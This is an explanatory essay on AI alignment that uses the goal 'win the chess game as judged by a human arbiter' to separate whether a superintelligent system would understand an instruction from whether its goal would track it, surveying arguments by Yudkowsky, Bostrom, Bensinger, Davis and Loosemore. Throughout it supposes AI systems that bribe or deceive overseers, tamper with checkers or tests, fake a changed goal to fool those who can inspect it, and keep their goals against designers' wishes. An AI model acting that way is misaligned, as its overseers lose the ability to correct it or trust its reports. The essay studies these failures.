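# Would a superintelligent AI understand a goal such as "win the chess game as judged by a human arbiter"?

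## The chess example and the three questions inside it

People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have long disagreed about what happens when a person gives a machine a goal in one short sentence of ordinary language. Whether a very capable system would understand the sentence is a separate question from whether it would do what the person meant, but arguments about the first often turn into arguments about the second without anyone noticing.

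The arbiter example helps distinguish the two. Someone tells a very capable AI to "win the chess game as judged by a human arbiter". Nobody has written a program that defines "arbiter", "judged" or "win", so the system has only the sentence and whatever it has learned about the world. The goal is relatively simple, because chess has detailed rules and most people can tell almost at once whether a given outcome counts as winning. If even this goal is hard to give an AI, "run the hospital well" is unlikely to be easier.

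### What an arbiter does

In chess, two players take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares. Each tries to win by checkmate, which means attacking the opponent's king and leaving the opponent no legal move. An arbiter supervises the game. Under Article 12 of the International Chess Federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), the arbiter makes sure that players observe the Laws, ensures fair play, watches the games (especially when players are short of time) and punishes offenders with anything from a warning to expulsion. The arbiter may intervene only in the cases that the Laws describe, and may not even remind a player who has forgotten to press the clock.

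Under Article 5.1.1, checkmate ends the game immediately, provided the mating move was legal, and nobody has to pronounce on it. An arbiter is therefore not much like a boxing judge, who scores a performance and then helps to name a winner. Arbiters are needed to judge matters such as whether a player's time has run out, whether a latecomer forfeits, and what a replacement clock should show when the old one is faulty. Each judgement is a ruling by a particular official on what happened and how the Laws apply to it, and it can be mistaken. FIDE therefore lets a player appeal against any decision of the arbiter, even after signing the scoresheet, unless the event has its own regulations on the point. An appeal would make no sense if winning just meant being declared the winner by the arbiter.

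The AI might also do things that no listener would accept as winning, such as paying the arbiter, threatening the arbiter's family, or replacing the arbiter with an accomplice. People who hear the instruction rule these out, mostly without being aware of it.

### Three readings of the instruction

The sentence has at least three readings:

1. **Announced result.** The arbiter declares the AI the winner, by whatever route.
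2. **Result under the rules.** The AI wins according to the written laws of chess.
3. **Considered verdict.** An informed, competent and uninfluenced arbiter would judge that the AI won.

In an ordinary game, all three questions have the same answer, which is why the instruction sounds unambiguous. The answers differ only in unusual cases.

If the AI bribes the arbiter, the announced result can differ from the result under the rules. For example, Black might checkmate the AI with a legal move, and the arbiter might still announce that the AI won. Under the Laws of Chess, the AI lost as soon as the checkmating move was complete.

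The announcement can also differ from the considered verdict when the arbiter is honest. Suppose the AI plays through a robot arm, and the arm slides a rook one square over while nobody is looking. Ten moves later the AI gives checkmate, and the arbiter sincerely declares it the winner. If the arbiter had found out during the game, Article 7.6 would have required the players to return to the position before the irregularity. The third reading includes the word "informed" because an honest arbiter can lack a relevant fact.

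The result under the rules and the considered verdict are harder to separate, because the Laws lean so heavily on the arbiter. One way is to find a gap. FIDE concedes in its preface that the Laws "cannot cover all possible situations", asks arbiters to reason from analogous situations, and warns that too detailed a rule might rob them of their freedom of judgement. A robot player finds a gap quickly. Article 4.1 requires a player to make each move with one hand. Using two hands and then pressing the clock counts as an illegal move, and a second illegal move normally loses the game. Suppose the robot has two grippers and uses both of them, once to castle and once to capture. Is a gripper a hand? The written Laws leave this open. An arbiter ruling in good faith might compare the robot to the assistant whom Article 4.9 allows for a player unable to move the pieces, or might decide that the rule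 against two hands exists for reasons that apply to grippers just as well. Either way there can be a considered verdict where the text alone supplies no result. (An AI would first have to get past Article 11.3.2, which bars players from having electronic devices in the venue without the arbiter's approval.)

The other way is to find a place where the text does supply a result, but a bad one. A player who arrives after the permitted time loses "unless the arbiter decides otherwise", and the permitted time is zero if the event's regulations don't set one. An AI that got its opponent's train cancelled would therefore win by forfeit if the arbiter knew nothing about the train, but an arbiter who did know would surely use the exception. Article 8.7 contains the same exception: an incorrect result that both players have signed stands unless the arbiter decides otherwise.

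The considered verdict seems closest to what most people would mean by the instruction, and the Laws rely on something like it in situations their text doesn't cover. It is also by far the least precise of the three. It is unclear how much the arbiter must know to count as informed, or what counts as influence. Bribes and threats plainly do, but so, in a sense, does a clear explanation of the position, and an AI could be very good at explaining. FIDE leaves these questions open. It assumes that arbiters have competence, sound judgement and "absolute objectivity", and asks players and federations to accept that view.

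### An engine's goal and a goal in English

Chess programs have beaten the best humans for years without raising any of these difficulties, because nobody gives them the arbiter example. A chess engine's goal is a short test on the position. Take a position *p* in which one side is to move. Let *L(p)* be the set of that side's legal moves, and let *A(p)* be true when its king is under attack. Then:

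- *p* is checkmate if *A(p)* is true and *L(p)* is empty;
- *p* is stalemate, a draw, if *A(p)* is false and *L(p)* is empty.

The Laws fix how every piece moves, so a programmer can compute both ingredients exactly. A goal of this kind is hand-coded, meaning programmers write it out explicitly instead of having the system learn it from data. Writing it takes no great skill at chess. In an exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell observed that one could in theory build a superhuman chess player without deeply understanding how to win, though one would have to know the rules (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

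The test contains no arbiter, no opponent with a life outside the game, and no room in which the game takes place, so an engine does nothing about any of them. According to the essay *Chess bots do not have goals*, such a program does not react when its opponent makes illegal moves, does not try to frustrate human opponents, and does not seek out more games to win. It cannot consider these actions, however large its network, because training never rewarded them.

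The essay adds that, within the domain of valid chess moves, the program does optimise winning or something close to it. But many different utility functions (rules that score outcomes as better or worse) look like "trying to win" when one sees only valid chess moves, and they can score everything else differently. The same is true of the three readings of the arbiter goal. A system aiming at the announced result and a system aiming at the considered verdict could play the same thousand clean games, move for move, and an observer with all the scoresheets could not tell the systems apart.

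Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, draws the same contrast with tic-tac-toe in *Superintelligent*. No amount of intelligence will beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe as a logical game, since correct play by both sides gives a draw. But in a real-world game that it strongly wanted to win, a sufficiently capable system might sabotage the other player. The arbiter example likewise places a logical game in a real-world setting that includes people.

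When a goal is stated in English, a programmer can't point to a line of code that defines winning. In a 2017 interview with the blogger jefftk, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that people can specify the goal very simply for many hard problems, such as recognising handwriting or winning at Go, and that machine learning has made much of its progress on these. In other cases, people may recognise a good solution but not know how to code it as a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. "Win the chess game" alone belongs in the first group, but adding "as judged by a human arbiter" moves the goal a good way toward the second.

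### Does it have the concept?

Here, a system understands a concept if its internal representation of that concept is good enough to predict and answer questions about it. A system understands "win as judged by an arbiter" if it can say how competent arbiters would rule on the bribe, the displaced rook, the grippers and the cancelled train, and on cases nobody has described to it before. The argument doesn't depend on whether real understanding involves anything more, such as conscious experience.

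Understanding in this sense is separate from skill at the game. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, understands nothing about arbiters, yet it has an Elo rating of about 3700, against a human record of 2882. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* says this gap gives the engine theoretical odds of roughly 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but argues that Stockfish does not understand chess better than all humans in every situation.

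It is also far from being a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. (Arbital's slightly stricter definition requires performance well beyond every human, or else optimal performance, in all cognitive domains.) Knowing how officials rule on disputes is an intellectual task, so a superintelligence would presumably be good at it. A "yes" to this first question is therefore easy to believe, at least once the system is that capable.

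### Does its goal refer to the concept?

A system's goal is what its choices are directed at, which may differ from what someone told it and from what it understands. A weaker player cannot predict the chess engine Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win, as If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains. Likewise, the smarter an AI acting in the wider world is, the more confidently we should be able to predict that it will achieve its goal, though this is reassuring only if we know what the goal is.

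Suppose the system's goal is the announced result. It may still understand the considered verdict very well. To deceive an honest arbiter, it would need to predict what would make the arbiter suspicious, which requires knowing what a fair win looks like. Similarly, a human card cheat usually knows the rules better than the victims do. Such a system understands the instruction even when it bribes or deceives an arbiter, so explaining the instruction again would not change what it does.

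Conversely, a child who has just learned chess may sincerely want to win fairly but have only a shaky idea of what the rules allow. The child's goal refers to the right thing even though the child's concept of it is still poor, and in this case more explanation does help.

### Does this happen before the system is too capable to correct?

A wrong goal matters less if people can notice it and change it. In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky imagined an advanced AI that works somewhat like Google Maps. The user enters a destination, the program returns a route, and if the route leads to the wrong place, the user enters a different destination. With such a system, the goal "win the chess game" could be badly wrong at first and still do little damage, because the user would see a bribe in the first proposed plan and add a constraint.

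Tallinn worried about what happens when that loop breaks. He thought that every form of "hard takeoff", a jump in capability too fast for people to react to, was dangerous because people could neither steer it once it had begun nor reverse it. He also doubted that a program that only reports its plans would stay that way, since someone could connect it to a trivial second program that carries them out. Not everyone accepts that there has to be a point of no return. The computer scientist Ernie Davis says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) that it is not all that difficult to build an AI that people can switch off, except when its designers are malicious or too much depends on the system.

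If there is such a point, it matters whether a system understands the considered verdict before or after reaching it. A system might acquire an excellent concept of the verdict only after it has become too capable to correct. By then it already has some goal, and its designers can no longer use the concept to repair it. If a weaker system acquires the concept earlier, they can at least try to point its goal at the concept, test the result on awkward cases, and start again when it fails.

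### Three positions

One position is that any system able to take over the world would have to understand concepts like "arbiter" and "win", so a disastrous misreading of the instruction is not a realistic danger. Davis holds a version of this position that rests on common sense. A second position is that the concept is very hard to write into the goal, whatever the system comes to understand. This fits a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (jefftk, 2017), that many tasks people care about are "extremely hard to convert into precise objectives". The third position is that a system can learn the goal from people, without a hand-coded definition, while it is still below human-level intelligence and its designers can still correct it. This hope fits Amodei's plea to jefftk for work on goals to start early.

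## The view that a system able to take over the world would understand

Tell people that a superintelligent AI might bribe the arbiter because someone told it to win, and many will answer that a machine clever enough to get away with bribery would be clever enough to know what the person meant. Spelled out, the answer is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. To take over the world, a system would have to predict people and outwit them.
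2. To predict and outwit people, it would need good models of what they mean and how they judge things.
3. Therefore a system that misreads "as judged by a human arbiter" is too weak to take over the world.

If a system needs good models of what people mean and judge to be able to take over the world, and having those models means it would understand the arbiter example, then a system that doesn't understand the example can't take over the world. This argument covers what a system knows and can do, but not what it aims at. Another step is needed to conclude that a system able to take over the world would also play fair.

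An early version of this view appeared in an online argument in 2006. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, had suggested giving superintelligent machines hard-wired recognition of human happiness, based on faces, voices and body language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces if its recogniser classified them together with smiling humans. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that even simple neural networks can learn to tell the two apart, and that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley from a face. In a message that June, Hibbard wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, people will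 also be able to build a good recogniser of human expressions.

Hibbard is probably right that the two abilities would improve together, but better recognition would only stop the machine from mistaking smileys for human faces. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that a machine with the goal of producing smiling human faces would still turn as much matter as it could into them, even if it never confused them with anything else.

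### Dangerous systems that are poor at understanding people

Few writers on either side believe that intelligence is a single thing, so that a system far ahead of humans in physics must also be far ahead in reading people. If it were, the premise that a takeover requires outwitting people would look obvious. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) complained that Bostrom treats intelligence as one quantity that can grow almost without limit. Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that the single scale was only a simplification, and that people should expect a general AI to specialise. He said it would probably learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering brings resources that serve almost any goal.

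If abilities can vary independently, that is a problem for the argument from capability, because a system could be superhuman at engineering and still have a poor grasp of what officials mean by a fair game. Bensinger's example is a community of AI scientists whose only advantage over human scientists is that they think a million times faster. They would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day, and the example doesn't require them to be good with people. Davis had written that running faster only saves time. Bensinger answered that saving time was the ability that worried Bostrom, though he allowed that some work can't be hurried. If a discovery needs a huge particle accelerator, someone has to build it first, and people would find it easier to keep watch in the meantime.

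Building an accelerator also requires hiring, buying and getting permission, so a system that can't manage people would have to do a lot of physical work without them.

Causing great damage may require less understanding of people than taking over the world. A system might design a pathogen or disable a power grid with only a crude idea of how people think. To hold power afterwards, it would have to deal with large numbers of people who hide things and change their plans, which is hard to do without predicting them. So the premise that the system would understand people is fairly safe for a lasting takeover against resistance, but much less safe for a sudden catastrophe. An AI that was brilliant at electronics and hopeless with people could never run the world, but it could still burn down the tournament hall because it misunderstood what arbiters count as winning.

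### What a manipulator has to know

Bostrom, however, credits his superintelligence with "social manipulation superpowers". Davis objected that such an AI would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, because one that came across as completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in dealing with them. Davis even saw some truth in an idea central to *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, that failing to understand other people's moral standards is a strategic weakness.

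To corrupt an arbiter well, the AI would also need to know what a fair win looks like. But it wouldn't need a view about the robot's grippers, because ordinary manipulation seldom depends on such cases. Whether the AI's model would extend to them depends on whether the considered verdict is a natural category, a grouping that a learner forms because it helps prediction.

People often tell the story of the misread instruction as a story about a genie, who grants a wish exactly as worded and ruins the person who made it. *Using computers to find a cure*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that such a literal-minded genie would be easier to build than one that grasps intent. *Using computers to find a cure* starts with software that has no grasp of language at all. Someone who types "cure cancer" at a command line gets an error message. To make use of an optimiser, a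 program that searches for the inputs with the highest score, researchers would have to build a crude biochemical model of healthy and cancerous cells and then score each candidate drug, for instance by

*V* = *c* × *h*,

where *c* is the fraction of the model's cancer cells that the drug strongly disrupts, and *h* is the fraction of its other cells that the drug leaves in working order. A poison that kills everything has *c* = 1 and *h* = 0, so it scores zero. The program may still produce surprises, but it has not misheard a wish.

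A machine that does respond to the spoken sentence receives only sound, which it has to explain by tracing the causes back through the air and the speaker's larynx to the thoughts behind the words. By that point it has a model of what the speaker wanted. Killing everyone would also end cancer, but that fact played no real part in producing the sentence, so finding the connection is a separate and very difficult problem. According to the post, the distinction between "told" and "meant" therefore "does not carve reality at the joints" and applies mainly to plausible deniability.

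This is persuasive for the arbiter example as stated, where the AI gets a sentence and nothing else. It would be odd for a system to interpret "arbiter" well enough to pick out the right person in the hall, and then stop short of working out what "judged" means. But a goal need not arrive as a sentence. In the replies to the post, one reader said that the usual worry is about a programmer who makes a mistake when translating the wish into formal criteria. Another offered a goal that has a short formal statement, reaches into the real world and involves no understanding of people: find a proof of theorem X, possibly using resources from outside. (The answer was that the obvious way to satisfy this goal would be to tamper with the proof checker.)

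Companies now offer AI agents that take instructions in English, but the wording of an instruction can still differ from its intent. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* gives the example of a coding agent that makes software pass its tests by editing the tests, and of an insurance agent that clears a backlog of claims by denying them all. A proposed "genie coefficient" would measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. A large coefficient wouldn't show that the agent had misunderstood, because an agent that understood the intent but pursued something else would score just as badly. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) mentions a finding that AIs under pressure use tools that their instructions explicitly ruled out, and an explicit ban is hard to misunderstand.

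### The smiling faces

On 27 October 2013, five people met to discuss MIRI's strategy and spent a good part of the meeting on this question. They were Yudkowsky; Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director; Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published a long transcript, which it had edited and paraphrased, so the wording is not always exact.

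Yudkowsky later used the smiles example to describe a different failure. At first, the AI can make its owner smile only by making the owner happy. Later it becomes able to produce smiles directly, by covering everything with tiny smiley faces, without making the owner happy. He called this a context change, a shift in circumstances or ability after which past good behaviour no longer predicts future behaviour. The programmers had watched the AI produce happiness 10,000 times, but they could infer nothing from those trials about what it would do with the new ability.

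Steinhardt thought that an AI whose model of the world was so brittle that it couldn't tell happiness from a smiley face would be extraordinarily dysfunctional, and he didn't see how it could get anything else done. Hibbard had made the same objection, but Yudkowsky now rejected its premise that the AI couldn't tell the two apart: "It totally understood the difference. You, the programmer, misunderstood what it was doing."

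Amodei then moved the objection from the AI to its designers. To make people smile, the AI would need a detailed model of what causes smiles, which ordinarily also makes people happy. It seemed weird to him that programmers would combine such a detailed model with such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers never knew what the goal was and had only a statistical record of the AI's behaviour.

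A record of clean chess games has the same limitation, since it is equally consistent with an AI that aims at the announced result and one that aims at the considered verdict. To learn which aim their AI has, the designers would have to look inside the system or change the circumstances.

Steinhardt had a good reply to part of this. The world changes all the time (his example was Google moving its web page to a new address), and a system that couldn't cope with change wouldn't last long enough to become dangerous. Yudkowsky responded by distinguishing beliefs from values. When a system holds a false belief, "reality bites back." A machine that thinks things fall upward will make bad predictions, and its healthy parts can detect the faulty one. But if someone altered 10% of the machine's goals, the other 90% couldn't detect the change, because no prediction would fail. So the pressure Steinhardt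 described weeds out systems with bad models of arbiters, but does much less to weed out those that have good models and aim at the announced result. In MIRI's summary of the meeting, which all five participants approved, Steinhardt and Amodei still find this class of failure implausible.

Amodei also imagined an AI that had grown up inside a game or a virtual world, and then got out with badly mistaken assumptions about how everything else works. Yudkowsky said it didn't sound very world-ending, which was Amodei's point. Amodei suggested that perhaps a large fraction of the AIs that might otherwise end the world would make this kind of mistake first, in which case there may be "some correlation between the AI being safe and it actually working". Yudkowsky accepted the correlation but said that all of it came from one direction. To be safe, an AI has to work, but "there's no corresponding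 'to actually work it has to be safe.'"

Some invented numbers show how both men could be right. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible designs work, and that 10 of these are safe, in the sense that they do what people meant however powerful they become. No design that fails to work is safe in this sense, though many are harmless. Then

- P(safe) = 10/1,000 = 1%;
- P(safe | works) = 10/100 = 10%.

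Learning that a design works raises the probability that it is safe tenfold. This is a strong correlation, but 90 of the 100 working designs are still unsafe. Amodei's suggestion is reassuring only if a high share of working designs are safe. For that to be true, something in the way people build AI would have to give working systems the right goals as well as good models.

### From understanding the instruction to following it

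Davis wrote that once an AI could understand human morality, he could hardly see what technical obstacle would keep designers from making the AI follow it. In his reply for MIRI, Bensinger objected that a person can come to understand a stranger's motivations without acquiring them. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Davis, because he was talking about a machine that people design, and nobody designs the person in Bensinger's example.

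Davis proposed that the designers specify a collection of admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the AI has read, and instruct it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because an AI might manipulate the preferences of living ones. Davis argued that the method resembles one of the ways people gain a moral sense, that it has fairly solid grounding and so is unlikely to settle on something bizarre, and that it is easy to explain. He offered the rule as a minimal standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving people, and did not claim that it could guide everyday decisions or that it contributed anything to ethics. He admitted that it would be impossible to use until an AI had very powerful understanding, but said that the same was true of all Bostrom's solutions.

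The proposal suits the arbiter example quite well. The AI could win only in ways that a list of respected dead arbiters would not have seriously disapproved of. Nobody can bribe or threaten them, which meets much of the requirement that the arbiter be uninfluenced. They would have disapproved of getting the opponent's train cancelled. They left no opinions about robot grippers, but Davis's rule excludes only what would have drawn their serious disapproval, and grippers would hardly have done that.

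Bensinger found the use of dead people interesting and noted that Bostrom also wanted to tie an AI's values to "an object at a particular time". But he thought it would be hard to put the instruction into the machine. Suppose the admirable person is Gandhi. If designers write the rule in code before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves, and they may get the definitions wrong (the seed AI argument applies here). If they wait until the AI is intelligent enough to understand the words, they have to rely on its help, and they need some reason to think its answers are honest. He also thought that progress on ethics would be harder to check than progress on computer vision, because people disagree more about the right answers and because an AI that fails at ethics doesn't necessarily become less powerful.

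Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, argued that the AI itself would repair a mismatch between its goal and what its designers meant. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) mainly criticised the story of an AI that sets out to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He wrote that any intelligent system would know that its abstract concepts have unclear edges, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that its conclusions may depend on where it cut a search short. If the AI goes ahead after its programmers tell it that the drip plan results from a design error, it is treating its own conclusions as beyond doubt, a policy Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In his view, a system that knows it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible contradicts itself. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*,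 Loosemore (2015) added that a system willing to ignore evidence in this case would presumably have done so throughout its development, and could never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore was attacking a view that others had expressed. In 2012, Muehlhauser and a colleague had described a "golem genie" that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", which does sound like a machine that fails to understand. Loosemore's argument is strong against that kind of machine, but weaker against the AI in Yudkowsky's smile story. Suppose an AI aims at the announced result and plans a bribe, and its designers protest that they never meant that. The AI believes that the bribe will produce the announcement and that the designers meant something else. Both beliefs are true, and they don't contradict each other. A reader of the 2015 essay made the same point with a goal labelled B001.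 An AI programmed to maximise B001 may realise that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, and carry on maximising it. Loosemore replied that this only repeated the standard view, which his essay had already shown to be incoherent, but that reply doesn't answer the objection.

He would be right about an AI whose goal is to do whatever the English sentence means. For that AI, "winning includes bribing the arbiter" is a belief about meaning that evidence can overturn, so it would treat the designers' protest as information about its own goal. Loosemore suggested "checking code" that compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended, which would make a system more like this. Yudkowsky had called the idea extremely good, but warned that an AI with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why it would rewire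 them before checking whether they approved of the rewiring. The answer depends on how the designers build the check. If approval is a condition that every plan must meet in advance, the AI has to ask the arbiter about the bribe before offering it. If approval is a quantity to maximise, bribing the arbiter is a good way to get more of it. Someone has to choose between these designs, however well the AI understands arbiters.

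A system that could take over the world by outmanoeuvring people would almost certainly understand the arbiter example, at least in ordinary cases, so it wouldn't bribe the arbiter out of confusion. Yudkowsky didn't dispute this in 2013. The remaining disagreement is about how the system's choices come to depend on the concept. Steinhardt, who didn't believe the smile story, described this problem at the meeting. He expected an AI to form categories for all the things people care about, if only to predict what they would do, but he said in MIRI's transcript that "there just won't be any connection that ties that to actions."

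## The view that the concept is hard to write into the goal

Steinhardt's remark about the missing connection to actions describes this view well, although he didn't hold it. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Bensinger do hold it, and none of them doubts that a superintelligence would understand the arbiter example. They worry that people would have set its goal early on, before they could write down what a fair win is, and would have used something simpler. The system would later learn what they had meant, but only as one more fact about the world, which would give it no reason to replace the goal it already had.

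### The seed AI argument

Bensinger argued in 2013, partly in reply to Loosemore, that a superintelligence could understand a person's wish and still have some other goal. He imagined a person who summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and is soon sitting in a heap of ashes. A superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built this one to hate people. If stupidity, weakness and malice were the only possible explanations, the disaster would be impossible, and anyone could make a safe AI by telling it to be friendly.

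The natural fix is to make "do what I mean" the goal. Bensinger objected that programmers have to give the machine this goal at the start, when it is only a seed AI, a system less able than a human that improves itself until it is superintelligent. A seed AI has to be good at rewriting software but not at understanding people, so it may not understand "do what I mean". Telling it to work out the true meaning of that sentence only gives it another sentence to interpret. The superintelligent system could explain exactly how the programmers should have written the goal, he argued, but they need that explanation before they build the seed.

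Applied to the arbiter example, the argument has five steps:

1. The programmers want a fair win, but the seed has no concept of one. They give it a stand-in that they can write, such as "the arbiter announces that you won".
2. The seed improves itself, and it judges each improvement by whether the announcement becomes more likely.
3. Some of the improvements are better models of people. The system can now predict how a competent arbiter would rule on the displaced rook and the cancelled train.
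4. It also knows that its programmers wanted a fair win and that a bribe would horrify them.
5. It still ranks plans by how likely they make the announcement, so if a bribe is the surest plan, it bribes the arbiter.

The system's understanding gets better throughout, and no step requires it to make a mistake.

Programmers might try telling the seed AI to discard its first goal once it is clever enough to know what they meant. Bensinger replied that this instruction has to be coded too. Someone must specify how the AI will recognise "what we meant", and if that specification is slightly wrong, the AI will carefully modify itself to pursue a slightly wrong goal.

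Programmers could also try to solve the problem of meaning first, by building a seed AI that can work out what any sentence means. Bensinger gave several reasons to expect this to be hard. Meaning may be ten thousand separate problems, because brains may encode different kinds of content in different ways. It may be impossible to work out what people mean without already knowing much of what they want. Language might even be messier than human values, since it evolved more recently and depends more on culture. And a system that understood every instruction would still need to know how to carry one out, because "do what you're told" doesn't specify how much damage the system may cause in the process.

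The argument depends on whether an AI becomes good at programming before it understands what people mean. Bensinger thought this was likely, because far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, and because an AI that programs badly can improve by testing its work against reality, while no similar test rewards right answers to ethical dilemmas. But he claimed only that the seed AI *need not* understand people. If a system learns what people mean while it is still weak, the argument's first step no longer holds, and programmers have something better than a stand-in to work with.

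In Bensinger's argument, the AI faithfully pursues the goal its programmers wrote, and the trouble comes from the difference between that goal and what they wanted. People often shorten the argument to a slogan about a genie that knows what you want and doesn't care, which makes it sound as if the AI hears its instructions and disobeys them. A critic who accepted this correction still objected that the argument shows only that such a failure is possible, while people use it to conclude that the failure is very likely. That seems right about the argument taken alone. Showing that the failure is likely also requires looking at how well people can write goals down.

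### Why more intelligence does not correct the goal

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system with a great deal of this skill could use it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He therefore argued against expecting a superintelligence to give up a pointless goal, as people sometimes do when they discover that theirs is pointless.

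Bostrom admitted some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also allowed that there might be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent. His thesis would still hold, because an agent could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty lets such facts motivate it. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly.

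The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible for a superintelligence. It doesn't imply that a superintelligence will probably have a strange goal, and Bostrom noted that it doesn't imply that any chosen goal is easy to install. It does imply that intelligence alone wouldn't necessarily turn an AI that wants the arbiter to announce its win into one that wants to win fairly.

Bostrom also had a reason to expect an AI to keep its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains it with a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The machine needs a criterion to decide which goal is better, and the one it has is how many paperclips each goal would produce.

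Suppose the AI's goal is for the arbiter to announce that it won. If it keeps that goal, it will bribe the arbiter whenever the game goes badly, and it expects the announcement 99% of the time (the percentages here are invented). If it adopts the goal of winning fairly, it expects the announcement 90% of the time. It judges both options by its present goal, so it keeps that goal, even if it knows that its designers would prefer the other one.

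Bostrom listed situations in which an agent would change its own final goals, and in two of them other people can see the goals or have wishes about them. If the organisers could read the AI's goal and refused to let it play until it wanted to win fairly, the AI would change its goal, because changing would give it a 90% chance of being announced the winner and keeping the old goal would give it none. If the organisers couldn't read its goal, it would do best by pretending to have changed. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* distinguishes a strong orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any goal can go with nearly any intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, on which each combination is possible in some environment. The case where the organisers can read the AI's goal is evidence against the strong thesis but is consistent with the weak one.

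*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) examines a different objection, raised by the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They say that the usual argument for AI risk needs its two premises to be about the same kind of intelligence, and they aren't. The premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, a collection of abilities at or above the human level. The orthogonality premise concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. If general intelligence includes the ability to assess goals, a system that has it might reject a bad one. A generally intelligent AI could write a good essay on why bribery defeats the point of chess. The two sides disagree about whether writing the essay would change its next move, and a definition of intelligence can't settle that disagreement.

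*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence comes with values built in. This may well be true of organisms, but it doesn't show which values an AI would have. If developers select an AI for getting arbiters to announce its victory, the same reasoning suggests that the AI would value getting that announcement.

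### The Outcome Pump

So a great deal depends on whether people can write down what they want. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) tests this with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time with a probability the user chooses for each outcome. Suppose a user sets it to reset 99% of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails. Heads is then kept 1% of the time and tails 99%, so the coin ends up tails at odds of 99 to 1.

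The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user holds up her photograph for its scanners to match to her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly moving it away from the centre. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and makes any future in which someone presses it extremely unlikely, but a flaming beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

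If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added condition excludes one disaster that the user has already thought of. The user also wants her unburned and not traumatised, and would accept the death of the family dog but not of a neighbour. The user never thinks of mentioning any of this to a human rescuer, who wouldn't consider blowing up the building. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

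Readers later took the essay as a prediction that AI would be bad at understanding people. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that this was never the point. The essay is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, and therefore how much a designer has to put into an AI's goal. A superintelligence might have all that information in its model of the world, but the designer would still have to get it into the part that chooses actions.

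His conclusion is too strong for weak machines, and the essay makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. A system that can think of only six ways to leave a building doesn't need a complete morality. For a superintelligence, though, the conclusion applies even in chess. The arbiter's considered verdict rules out the bribe and the cancelled train, but it covers only the game. If the AI seized a city's power stations the month before to calculate better openings, and then played impeccably, a fully informed arbiter might have to agree that it won.

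### Four ways to write the arbiter goal

A programmer who wants to write down the arbiter goal has an easier start than the owner of the Outcome Pump, because the Laws of Chess already exist. The programmer would naturally begin with the test for checkmate. A chess engine applies this test to a position in its own memory, which only legal moves can change, but an AI in a tournament hall has to apply it to whatever its camera reports. That AI can pass the test by rearranging the pieces while nobody is looking, holding a photograph of a mated king in front of the lens, or overwriting the part of its memory where the position is stored. Even if the programmer also demands a complete record of legal moves from the starting position, the AI can pass by threatening the opponent into playing legal moves that lead to checkmate, because nothing in the test refers to the opponent's state of mind.

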